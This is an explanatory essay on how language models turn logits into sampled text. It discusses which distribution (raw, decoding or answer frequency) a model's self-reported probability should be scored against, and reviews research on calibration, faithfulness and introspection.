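# Which distribution a language model's probability self-report should be scored against

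## How a language model's output probabilities become text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate program uses those probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Because the probabilities are stored as numbers, a researcher with access to them can ask the model how likely it is to give a certain answer and check its reply against them.

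The accuracy of a model's statement about its own probabilities depends on which probabilities it is checked against. Suppose a model says that it would answer A with probability 0.5, and the network does compute a probability of 0.5 for A. The service people use gives A 0.69, because it shifts probability toward the likelier options and removes the least likely ones before picking. Under another common setting, the service gives A a probability of 1. The model's statement is exactly right by the first number, off by 0.19 by the second, and off by 0.5 by the third.

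Such a statement is a *self-report*, which is anything a model says, in numbers or words, about the probability of its own output. A distribution is a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, that sum to 1. The *reference distribution* is the one that a self-report is scored against. The three verdicts differ because each is based on a different reference distribution, and choosing between them requires knowing where each number comes from.

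### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, and for the company's model Claude it is about 3.5 characters of English. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand. The *context* is everything the network takes in when it computes the next token: the instructions, the user's question, and the model's output so far.

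The network uses the context to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. As Aboulalaâ explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), it first compresses the whole context into a single list of a few thousand numbers. Each token has its own list of the same length. To get the token's logit, the network takes the inner product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

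A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the probability of that token is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question with a single token, A, B, C or D, and the logits for these tokens are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. If we ignore the small probability on the rest of the vocabulary, softmax gives A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05.

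Adding 5 to all four logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Aboulalaâ therefore describes logits as defined only up to a shift. Only the gaps between them affect the probabilities (the gap of 0.51 between A and B makes A about 1.67 times as likely as B). If a model reported only that its logit for A was 2.30, a listener could not tell how likely A is, so it makes sense to ask for probabilities instead.

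Even when an answer is a single letter, the vocabulary may contain several tokens that a reader would take for that answer, such as the letter with and without a space before it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measures how strongly a model leans towards "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and it adds up the probabilities of the common variants, including those with a leading space or in capitals. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give the general rule that the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. In the running example, each of the four figures is already the total over every spelling of its letter.

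### From probabilities to text

At this point there are four numbers and still no answer. The full chain from network to text runs as follows.

1. The network reads the context and outputs a logit for every token.
2. The program divides all the logits by a number T, the *temperature*. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution that softmax will produce, and one above 1 flattens it.
3. The program may then filter. *Top-k* filtering keeps only the k likeliest tokens; *top-p* filtering keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach p. Either way the program rescales what it has kept so that it sums to 1.
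4. The program draws one token at random from what remains.
5. The program appends that token to the context and returns to step 1, until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Only step 1 belongs to the network. The rest is the work of the surrounding program.

Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line. On a line of length 1, each token gets a segment as long as its probability. With the raw values of the example, A's segment runs from 0 to 0.50, B's from 0.50 to 0.80, C's from 0.80 to 0.95, and D's from 0.95 to 1. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. If the number is 0.62, the program correctly picks B, even though A is more likely. Many programs also offer *greedy decoding*, which skips the random draw and always picks the most likely token. That is how the service in the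 opening puzzle could give A a probability of 1.

In principle, all the randomness comes from sampling the next token, because the same context and parameters always yield the same logits. Real services deviate slightly from this, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

Real programs also do more than the five steps. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can ban certain words, add a fixed bonus to chosen tokens and penalize repetition, all before it applies the temperature. According to its documentation, when a researcher requests probabilities, the current version by default returns the network's own probabilities from before any of these changes. According to a comment in the code, the previous version returned the probabilities used for sampling, after penalties and temperature. Two researchers using different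 versions could therefore request the same quantity for the same question and model and unknowingly get different numbers.

For a long time users could choose the temperature and the filters, within limits. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set a default temperature of 1.0 for developers, that the Chinese company DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and that the closed chat products do not disclose their settings. Some companies have recently removed the choice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. For the preceding model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page allows a temperature of 1.0 or none, a top-p of 0.99 or none, and no top-k. Developers who work with such a model cannot test the effect of different settings, and in many cases they cannot read the network's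 probabilities either.

The network does not receive these settings either. Unless someone writes the temperature into the context, the context reflects it only through the tokens the program has already drawn, which may look fairly predictable or fairly erratic.

Step 5 matters because it makes all later text depend on each randomly drawn token. Aboulalaâ estimates that if implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Filtering exists largely to keep such tokens from being drawn. In the running example, no earlier draw affects the answer, because the answer is one token long and the loop runs once. But if the model first writes out a page of reasoning, the probability of A at the final step depends on what that page contains and can differ from one run to the next.

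### What a self-report can look like

The same loop produces a model's self-report. When a model writes "50%", the program has drawn those tokens from a distribution, and a second run might produce "60%". The self-report also follows a different context from the answer it describes. The network computes 0.50 for A when the context ends with the four-option question. When the context ends with a question about how the model would answer, the network computes probabilities for the words of a reply. Nothing in the mechanism forces that reply to agree with the earlier 0.50, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

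The simplest form of self-report, and the easiest to score, is a percentage for one answer. Verbal hedges, such as "likely" or "almost certain", first need to be translated into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how consistent that translation is. It gives a model a number between 0 and 100, asks for the word or short phrase that best describes that probability, and then asks what number the phrase stands for. It does this five times for each of 30 numbers. The final number may differ from the original because the model expresses only a handful of distinct values, or because its mapping from numbers to words disagrees with its mapping from words to numbers. A verbal self-report may therefore score poorly because of how the model uses the word "likely", rather than because of what it can report about its own output.

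Experimenters can reduce this problem by fixing the scale in advance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten phrases, each with a range, such as 0.5 to 0.6 for "Better than even" and 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". The phrases in that paper describe how likely an answer is to be correct, not how likely the model is to give it. Even a scale this coarse would separate two of the candidates in the puzzle, since 0.69 counts as "Likely" and 0.50 does not.

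A model can also list all the answers with a probability for each. This gives more information than a single percentage, but Wagner and Abend point out that nothing makes the stated probabilities sum to 1, as softmax does for the network's. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compare such lists with next-token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They asked three models to estimate how a given country's people would answer, and also recorded the probabilities of the option letters when the models answered as a typical member of that group. The most likely answer on the list differed from the most likely option letter on 37 percent of the questions. The lists were also much flatter than the next-token probabilities, which were concentrated on one or two options. These results show that a model's stated percentages and its next-token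 probabilities can differ widely, so one cannot simply stand in for the other, but they don't show a failure of self-knowledge, because the lists described other people's opinions.

Finally, a model can predict its most likely output without giving a probability. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance a particular word of their own reply, anywhere from the first to the tenth, without reasoning first. The ten models in their table scored between 38 and 60 percent. Such predictions are easy to check, and they can show that a model has some information about its output. But only a numerical prediction can show which distribution that information is about, because temperature, top-k and top-p never change which token is most likely. In the running example, "I would answer A" is correct both before and after these steps.

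### The candidates, and why the choice matters

A self-report could be scored against any of three distributions. The *raw distribution* is the set of next-token probabilities that softmax gives at temperature 1 with no filtering. In the example, these are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The *decoding distribution* is the one from which the program draws a token, after temperature and any filtering. *Answer frequency* is the probability that a complete run ends in a given answer, which a researcher estimates by running the model many times and counting the answers.

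The choice of distribution matters when researchers use self-reports as evidence about introspection. Naphade and colleagues define one kind of introspection as the ability to form accurate beliefs about one's own *policy*, meaning the output distribution by which a model chooses actions. This definition could refer to more than one distribution. In one experiment, they used as the target a model's choice in an ethical dilemma, averaged over ten runs with written-out reasoning, which is close to an answer frequency. When GPT-5.2 predicted that choice without reasoning, its predictions were much closer to the target than its immediate answers were. The same predictions could have looked like errors if the researchers had scored them against the immediate answers.

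Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model shows a minimal form of introspection when it correctly infers its own temperature setting. But the temperature is applied after the network has finished computing, so unless the temperature is given in the context, the model has to infer it from the text it has produced, which an outsider could also read. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts a report as being about the model's own computation only if it carries more information than a copy of the model could infer from the visible output alone. This stricter standard tests for *privileged access*, a model's ability to learn something about itself that an equally informed outsider could not learn as well.

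The raw distribution is a natural place to look for privileged access, because the network computes it and an outsider who sees only the text does not have it. The decoding distribution depends partly on settings that the network never receives, such as temperature. If the operator lowers the temperature, the network still computes 0.50 for A, so a model that still reports 0.5 describes the raw distribution correctly but misstates how often users will get A.

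## The chance of giving an answer and the chance that it is right

In the running example, the network would compute 0.50 for A whether or not A is the right answer. Suppose the right answer is C, and someone asks the model "How confident are you in A?" If it replies "50%", that exactly matches its probability of outputting A under the raw distribution. But as a statement about the quiz question, the reply gives a 50% chance that A is right when A is wrong.

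"How confident are you?" can mean how likely the model is to give this answer or how likely the answer is to be true. The model's own distribution is the reference only for the first, because the second depends on facts about the world. Most research on "confidence" is about the second. For example, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define a confidence score as how likely a model's answer is to be correct, and they prompt the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct".

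Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the two quantities separate symbols. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$c(x,y) = P(y \text{ is the correct answer to } x), \qquad g(x,y) = P(\text{a sampled response to } x \text{ gives } y).$$

Here $c$ is a *credence*, a degree of belief that a claim about the world is true. The correct answer is fixed, so the uncertainty in $c$ comes from missing knowledge, whereas the randomness in $g$ comes from sampling the answer. Matta and colleagues point out that a large body of work treats $c$ and $g$ as equal, usually without saying so, and name this assumption *sampling faithfulness*.

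The assumption can't hold at every temperature. In the opening puzzle, the service's settings raised the chance of A from 0.50 to 0.69 without adding any information about the quiz question. The wording of the prompt also changes an answer's probability. Kim and Kang took fixed sets of answers and measured the probability each model assigned them (averaged over the tokens of each answer) after two different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, although the correctness of the answers hadn't changed.

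### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend argue that people want three different distributions from language models and often mistake one for another. The *completion distribution* describes how text tends to continue. The *response distribution* describes what a model should output when someone wants the best answer. The *event distribution* describes how likely things are to happen in the world.

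Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70 percent of the time, and people writing about coin flips mention heads in 85 percent of cases. An ideal model would then treat three requests differently.

| Request | Ideal probability of heads | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the sentence "I flipped the coin and it landed on" | 0.85 | How people write about coins |
| Guess how the next flip will land | 1.00 | The most accurate guess |
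| State how likely the coin is to land heads | 0.70, written out as a number | The coin |

A model can guess heads every time, as the 1.00 in the second row shows, without being overconfident. If it guesses heads with probability $q$, it is right with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when $q = 1$. A model that always guesses heads is right 70 percent of the time, while one that guesses heads 70 percent of the time, to match the coin, is right only 58 percent of the time.

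Each of the three numbers correctly answers a different question. A model could say "I would guess heads every time, and the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time" without contradicting itself. But if it reported 70 percent as its chance of guessing heads, it would be off by 30 percentage points.

The first and third rows would match if the training text consisted entirely of faithful reports by people who had seen the outcome, but it rarely does. Wagner and Abend mention earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

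In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 phrasings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favored heads. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads. Models without instruction training mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated rate. If such a model gives heads a probability of 70 percent for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the match is probably luck.

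Wagner and Abend's distributions are ideals, and a model's actual output may match none of them. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama-3, when told to flip a coin, produced heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. Llama-3 imitated a fair coin badly, but "I would say heads 100 percent of the time" would have been an accurate self-report, because a self-report has to describe what the model does.

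### A model that always gives the same wrong answer

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run and gives that answer a probability of 100 percent. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the probability is meant to predict how often the model says Sydney, it gets a perfect score of $(1-1)^2 = 0$. If it is meant to predict whether Sydney is correct, it gets the worst possible score, $(1-0)^2 = 1$, because the capital is Canberra. A report of 0 percent would reverse the two scores.

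A model's stated confidence is called *calibrated* if 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent are correct, and likewise for every other number. It is called *faithful* if it matches the model's own distribution. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes matching the model's intrinsic confidence from matching externally judged factuality. The Sydney report is faithful, but it counts against calibration because every answer given 100 percent would have to be correct.

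In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use a similar case to argue for faithfulness. They imagine a model that is very confident in a falsehood it learned from conspiracy channels. Calibration may require the model to hedge the claim heavily, which would misrepresent its own confidence. They measure that confidence by how consistently the model repeats an answer.

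Models often give the same wrong answer every time they are asked a question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers that models had given under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each question at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time.

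Agreement between runs still carries some information about truth. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones, with values between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal is weakest where people make the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for a related measure of how much a model's answers vary.

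For some models, the chance of giving an answer and the chance that it is right are about equal on average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which have had only the first stage of training on text, are well calibrated when they answer without reasoning first. For example, answers they give about 70 percent of the time are right about 70 percent of the time. Letting these models reason, or training them further on rewards, can make the two chances differ.

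The training objective doesn't guarantee that a model's chance of giving an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Aboulalaâ notes that the objective pushes a model towards calibration about the next token, and a false statement can be a very likely continuation. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward meant to make agreement between runs track correctness, which would be unnecessary if agreement always tracked correctness already.

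Matta and colleagues tested whether agreement between a model's sampled answers behaves like a credence, using questions that need two facts in sequence. They sampled 16 answers to the full question, and 16 more to its second half with the first fact supplied. Answering the full question correctly entails answering the second half correctly, so a coherent believer can't be more confident about the whole than about the half. Yet agreement was higher for the full question in 31 percent of cases. Either the model has no coherent credences, or its answer frequencies don't reveal them. Either way, researchers can't simply treat how often a model gives an answer as its degree of belief in that answer.

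### What it takes to check each kind of report

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models to be consistent with themselves. Comparing a model's outputs with each other reveals many of the failures they discuss. To test for flattery, for example, a researcher can ask the same question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion, and see whether the answer changes. Such tests often need no outside source of truth.

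They treat a model's descriptions of itself in the same way, by comparing what it says about its behavior with the behavior. Calibration is one of their cases. The model states a probability $q$ that it will answer a question correctly, and then answers it $N$ times. Its score is

$$\text{score}\left(q,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The function called "score" is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that a forecaster can't beat on average by stating anything other than the true probability. Squared error is an example. Pres and colleagues remark that calibration differs from their other examples here, because the model can't compute $a_i$ itself. Someone has to supply the correct answer.

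We can score a self-report about behavior with the same formula by replacing $a_i$ with $b_i$, which is 1 if run $i$ gives the answer named in the report. Suppose a less consistent model answers Sydney in 14 of 20 runs and Canberra in 6. If it reported a 70 percent chance of answering Sydney, counting the answers is enough to show that the report was right. The best report of its chance of answering correctly would be 30 percent, but checking that requires knowing that the capital is Canberra. A researcher whose answer key wrongly listed Sydney would calculate 70 percent instead, but that error would not affect the check of the first report.

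A self-report can be scored against the model's behavior even when nobody knows the right answer, or when there isn't one, as with forecasts, ethical dilemmas and matters of taste. This still takes some judgment, because someone must decide whether "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" count as the same answer.

A model can do well on either score for trivial reasons. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may satisfy a consistency measure in a degenerate way. An extreme case would be a model that answers "I don't know" to every question and correctly reports that it will. Matta and colleagues describe a similar problem for calibration. A model that gets 60 percent of a test right and says "60%" every time has a calibration error of zero, but its reports don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A useful test of either kind needs questions on which the true values differ, so that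 a constant report scores badly.

### Should correctness be the reference?

The case for scoring against correctness is that users need to know whether an answer is right. Someone who asks for a safe drug dose gets little help from learning that the model would give the same answer tomorrow. Matta and colleagues list further uses for reliable confidence, such as declining to answer or handing a question to a stronger model. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reply that honest uncertainty is useful too, because an error does less harm when the model hedges it. But such hedging helps only when the model is uncertain, and in the Sydney case it isn't.

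Wagner and Abend make a different objection to faithfulness, aimed at the 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. To be as accurate as possible, a model should always give its best answer, even if that answer has only a 60 percent chance of being right. It could reasonably give the same birth date on every run and add "but I'm not sure" each time. The 2024 measure would penalize this as needless hedging, because it uses repetition as a sign of confidence. This is a good objection to inferring a credence from repeated answers, but it doesn't apply to a self-report that is explicitly about output, such as "I would give this date every time".

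Predicting whether a model's answer is correct tests knowledge of the world as well as self-knowledge. Anyone who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra can predict that a model that answers Sydney will be wrong, without knowing how the model works. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes a concern from earlier studies that programs trained to predict a model's correctness from its internal activity may be picking up features of the question or the answer, such as an obscure topic, that any observer could use.

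A high score against correctness is weak evidence of privileged access, and a low score doesn't rule it out. The Sydney model might have perfect access to its own output distribution and still be bad at geography. To test whether a model has access to its own probabilities, it is better to score its self-reports against its behavior, even though users will usually care more about correctness.

A model asked how likely an answer is to be correct may instead report how likely it is to give that answer, and the reverse can also happen. Kim and Kang supplied models with answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. The stated probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given. They may therefore partly reflect what the model tends to say. Questions to which a model reliably gives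 the same wrong answer help distinguish the two kinds of report. The probability stated for that answer should be near 100 percent if it tracks the model's behavior and near zero if it tracks correctness. On questions that the model reliably gets right, both would be near 100 percent.

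## The distribution the network computes before sampling

The raw distribution for a context $c$ fits in one formula. Following *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), let $h_c$ be the list of numbers into which the network compresses the context, and $U$ a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The probability of token $v$ is then

$$p(v \mid c) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_c)_v.$$

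The notation should include the context because the raw distribution depends on the exact string of tokens the model is given, not only on the model and the question.

Because logits are defined only up to a shift, a researcher can score a report of probabilities or of differences between logits, but not of a single logit. A difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

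$$z_A - z_B = \ln p(A \mid c) - \ln p(B \mid c).$$

If a model outputs "A is about 1.7 times as likely as B", that claim can therefore be checked even though it gives neither probability. The constant shift in the logits rarely causes problems for researchers. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used log probabilities from the companies' APIs instead of logits, and these give the same distribution. A bigger obstacle was that OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens.

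### The case for the raw distribution

The argument for scoring self-reports against the raw distribution has three premises.

1. Introspection concerns the model's own states.
2. The raw distribution is the last thing the network computes before a token appears, so it is the network's final word on what comes next.
3. The raw distribution doesn't depend on the user's temperature or filters, which belong to the surrounding program.

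For a fixed context, sampling settings do not change the raw distribution. But users and operators also write the context, and rewording it can change the raw distribution as much as a change in temperature changes the distribution used for sampling. In a long answer, the settings also affect the raw distribution for later tokens, because they influence which earlier tokens are drawn and added to the context.

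Saying that introspection concerns the model's own states leaves open which states. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, has 64 layers, and each passes on a list of 5,120 numbers for every token. The reason given for preferring the raw distribution to all of these is that it comes last, but coming last is actually a disadvantage.

### What later steps can read of earlier ones

A language model processes each token through its layers in order. At each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets the current token draw on what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity at one layer and described how attention in the layers above can carry the change to later tokens. Attention can't carry the top layer's output forward in this way, because there is no layer above it. That output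 becomes logits, which the program uses to draw a token but never feeds back into the network.

Later steps therefore receive the drawn token and the intermediate activity of earlier steps, but not the final logits. A model that writes "50%" for A can't be copying the 0.50 it computed earlier. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) makes the same point, and adds that a model could plausibly have access to an earlier signal that correlates with the probabilities. Alternatively, the model could compute the answer again while preparing the report.

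Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores a summary of its confidence at the line break just after its answer, before it is asked for it, and retrieves it later. They had the model answer trivia questions and then state how confident it was that each answer was correct. Altering the model's activity at the line break moved the stated confidence up or down. When they blocked the position where the model states its confidence from attending to the line break, about 21 percent of the stated values changed. Blocking attention to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking attention to an irrelevant token.

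The stored information was not a copy of the raw distribution. The same interventions had no effect at the position that produces the logits for the first word of the answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38 percent. But Kumaran and colleagues asked about correctness, so a low match with output probability does not mean the self-report failed. Their result shows that a model can store and retrieve an assessment of its answer, but not whether it also stores how likely it was to give that answer.

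A model may be unable to use a signal stored in its own activity. Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo 3 32B's internal activity for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the model's activity found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time.

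A model could instead work out what it would answer and then read off the property in question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this *self-simulation* and accepts that it can involve privileged access, because nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models' advantage in predicting themselves to their own learned abstractions, but doesn't take this as a sign that they are aware of their own processing. To report a probability through self-simulation, the model must represent how strongly it leans towards A, not just which answer it would give, and it must do so in a layer early enough to affect the words of the report.

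The raw distribution can still serve as a reference, since a report can be accurate about something the model can't read directly. But the reason for preferring it no longer holds, because being last makes the raw distribution less accessible to a later report than the activity that precedes it.

### The context problem

A model reports its probabilities in a different context from the one in which it answers, so the report could be scored against either of two raw distributions. Suppose the model assigns answer A a probability of 0.50 when it sees only the question, but would assign it 0.65 if asked to answer during a conversation about its own probabilities. A report of 65 percent would then be correct for the current context but not for the original one.

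Such shifts are common. Ackerman gave models the same questions first in a plain test and then in a game. When the models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from their test answers nearly 30 percent of the time, although the game gave them no reason to change.

The damage depends on where the request for a self-report appears. If it follows the original question and answer, as in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, later steps can still access the activity that produced the answer. If the researcher instead quotes the question in a new prompt, the original computation doesn't happen in that run, and the model has to simulate it.

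*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) also compare what models say with their next-token probabilities. In all four studies, the reference comes from outside the report, though not always from the bare question.

| Study | Context of the reference probabilities | Context of the report or decision |
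|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | The question, as the model answers it | The same question and answer, then a request for confidence |
| Song and colleagues | A bare sentence, or the beginning of one | A question comparing two sentences or words |
| Ackerman | The quiz question in a plain test | A game with a teammate and a record of earlier questions |
| Zeng and colleagues | The quiz question plus an instruction to reply with one letter | A prompt that quotes the question and asks about probabilities |

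### The spelling problem

The raw distribution covers tokens, but people ask about answers. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the network gives 0.40 to the token "Paris", 0.15 to " Paris" with a leading space, and 0.35 to "The". After "The", it continues with "capital is Paris" with probability 0.90. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it, so the full sentence contributes $0.35 \times 0.90 = 0.315$. Altogether Paris gets

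$$0.40 + 0.15 + 0.315 = 0.865.$$

A model's report of 87 percent is very close to the probability that it gives the answer, but 47 percentage points above the probability that its first token is "Paris". The model therefore looks overconfident if its report is scored against that first token alone.

When the program samples at temperature 1 with no filtering, this sum over all the strings equals the answer frequency, because it includes every way a run can end in Paris. The raw distribution does not itself define the probability of an answer longer than one token, so the definition has to come from another candidate distribution.

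Researchers usually avoid the sum by restricting the form of the answer. Rubin and colleagues take the highest-scoring spelling of each label. This identifies the model's preferred label, but it would estimate the probability of Paris as 0.40 and discard the probability of its other spellings. Ackerman analyzes token probabilities only for multiple-choice questions, because the probabilities of free short answers are hard to summarize. Song and colleagues add "My answer is" to the end of their questions so that the next token is likely to be the answer, and Zeng and colleagues tell the model to reply with a single letter. Adding words to the prompt reduces the spelling problem but makes the context problem worse.

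### String probabilities as the truth

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment they used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The reference was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two strings, $\ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$. They then asked the model to compare or judge the sentences, using eight wordings, and measured how much more likely it was to reply "1" than "2".

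The models usually favored the grammatical sentence in both their replies and their string preferences, but the two measures often differed on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's replies and its own string preferences never exceeded 0.25.

To test for privileged access, Song and colleagues compared each model's replies with its own string preferences and with those of other models. Similarity alone might make a model better at predicting itself than at predicting a different model, so they included near-identical versions of OLMo, trained on the same data in a different order. Among these versions, replies correlated at about 0.134 with the model's own preferences and at 0.145 with those of the others. A second experiment asked which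 of two words better continues a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences. The advantage for a model's own preferences there was between 0.003 and 0.008 and was never statistically significant.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replies predicted even the model's own preferences poorly. Suppose a twin's string preferences correlate at 0.95 with the model's own. Replies that tracked the model's preferences perfectly would correlate at 1 with them and at 0.95 with the twin's, a clear gap. Replies that correlate at only 0.15 with the model's preferences, with the rest being noise, would correlate at about 0.14 with the twin's, and an experiment could easily miss a gap that small. The low correlation between the replies and the model's own preferences is the stronger finding, and it can be measured without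 a twin.

But the low correlation may not be a failure of self-report either. Only three of the eight wordings in the grammar experiment are about what the model would produce. The others are about which sentence is better, or whether a sentence is grammatical or acceptable. A model that correctly calls a sentence ungrammatical hasn't misreported its probability of writing it. The main correlations are averaged over all eight wordings, none of which calls for a percentage. The study is a good reason not to treat a model's judgments about language as a readout of its string probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would say if someone asked for those probabilities directly.

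### Decisions that follow token probabilities

Ackerman avoids self-reports and tests whether models act on their uncertainty. In the *Delegate Game*, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it finds hard.

Ackerman measured uncertainty by the *entropy* of the option probabilities in the plain test,

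$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 when four options are equally likely. The running example has an entropy of about 1.65. The analysis controlled for outward signs of difficulty, including the length and topic of the question and the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Most of the models that return token probabilities still delegated more when their entropy had been higher. The partial correlation, meaning the correlation that remains after the controls, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. When Ackerman used the correctness of the earlier answer instead of entropy, the highest value for any model was 0.3.

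This is better evidence than Song and colleagues' for a usable signal related to the raw distribution, but the signal could be crude. Entropy stays the same if A and C swap probabilities, so a model could play the game well using a signal that doesn't identify the most probable answer. The game also can't single out the raw distribution, because a question with high entropy at temperature 1 will usually also have relatively high entropy at temperature 0.7, and the delegation decisions would correlate with both entropies.

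In Ackerman's other game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and must choose a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on this work, found that models that switched chose the option that was originally second most likely between 44 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick among the other three. This could mean that the models identified their first choice and avoided it. Ackerman checked for other strategies, such as adding randomness, and could rule them out on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as perfect self-knowledge would require.

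### Asking for the numbers

Zeng and colleagues come closest to asking a model for its raw distribution. Their LOGIT-ESTIMATION task, one of ten self-prediction tests, uses multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a dataset built to detect social bias. The model has to give the difference in probability between its two most likely answers in one version, and identify the second most likely answer in the other. In the running example, the correct replies would be 0.20 and B.

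Despite the task's name, the reference consists of probabilities. The researchers apply softmax to the log-probabilities of the option letters alone. If the letters had probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 in the full distribution, this would rescale them to 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The reference therefore describes how the model would choose if it had to reply with one of the letters.

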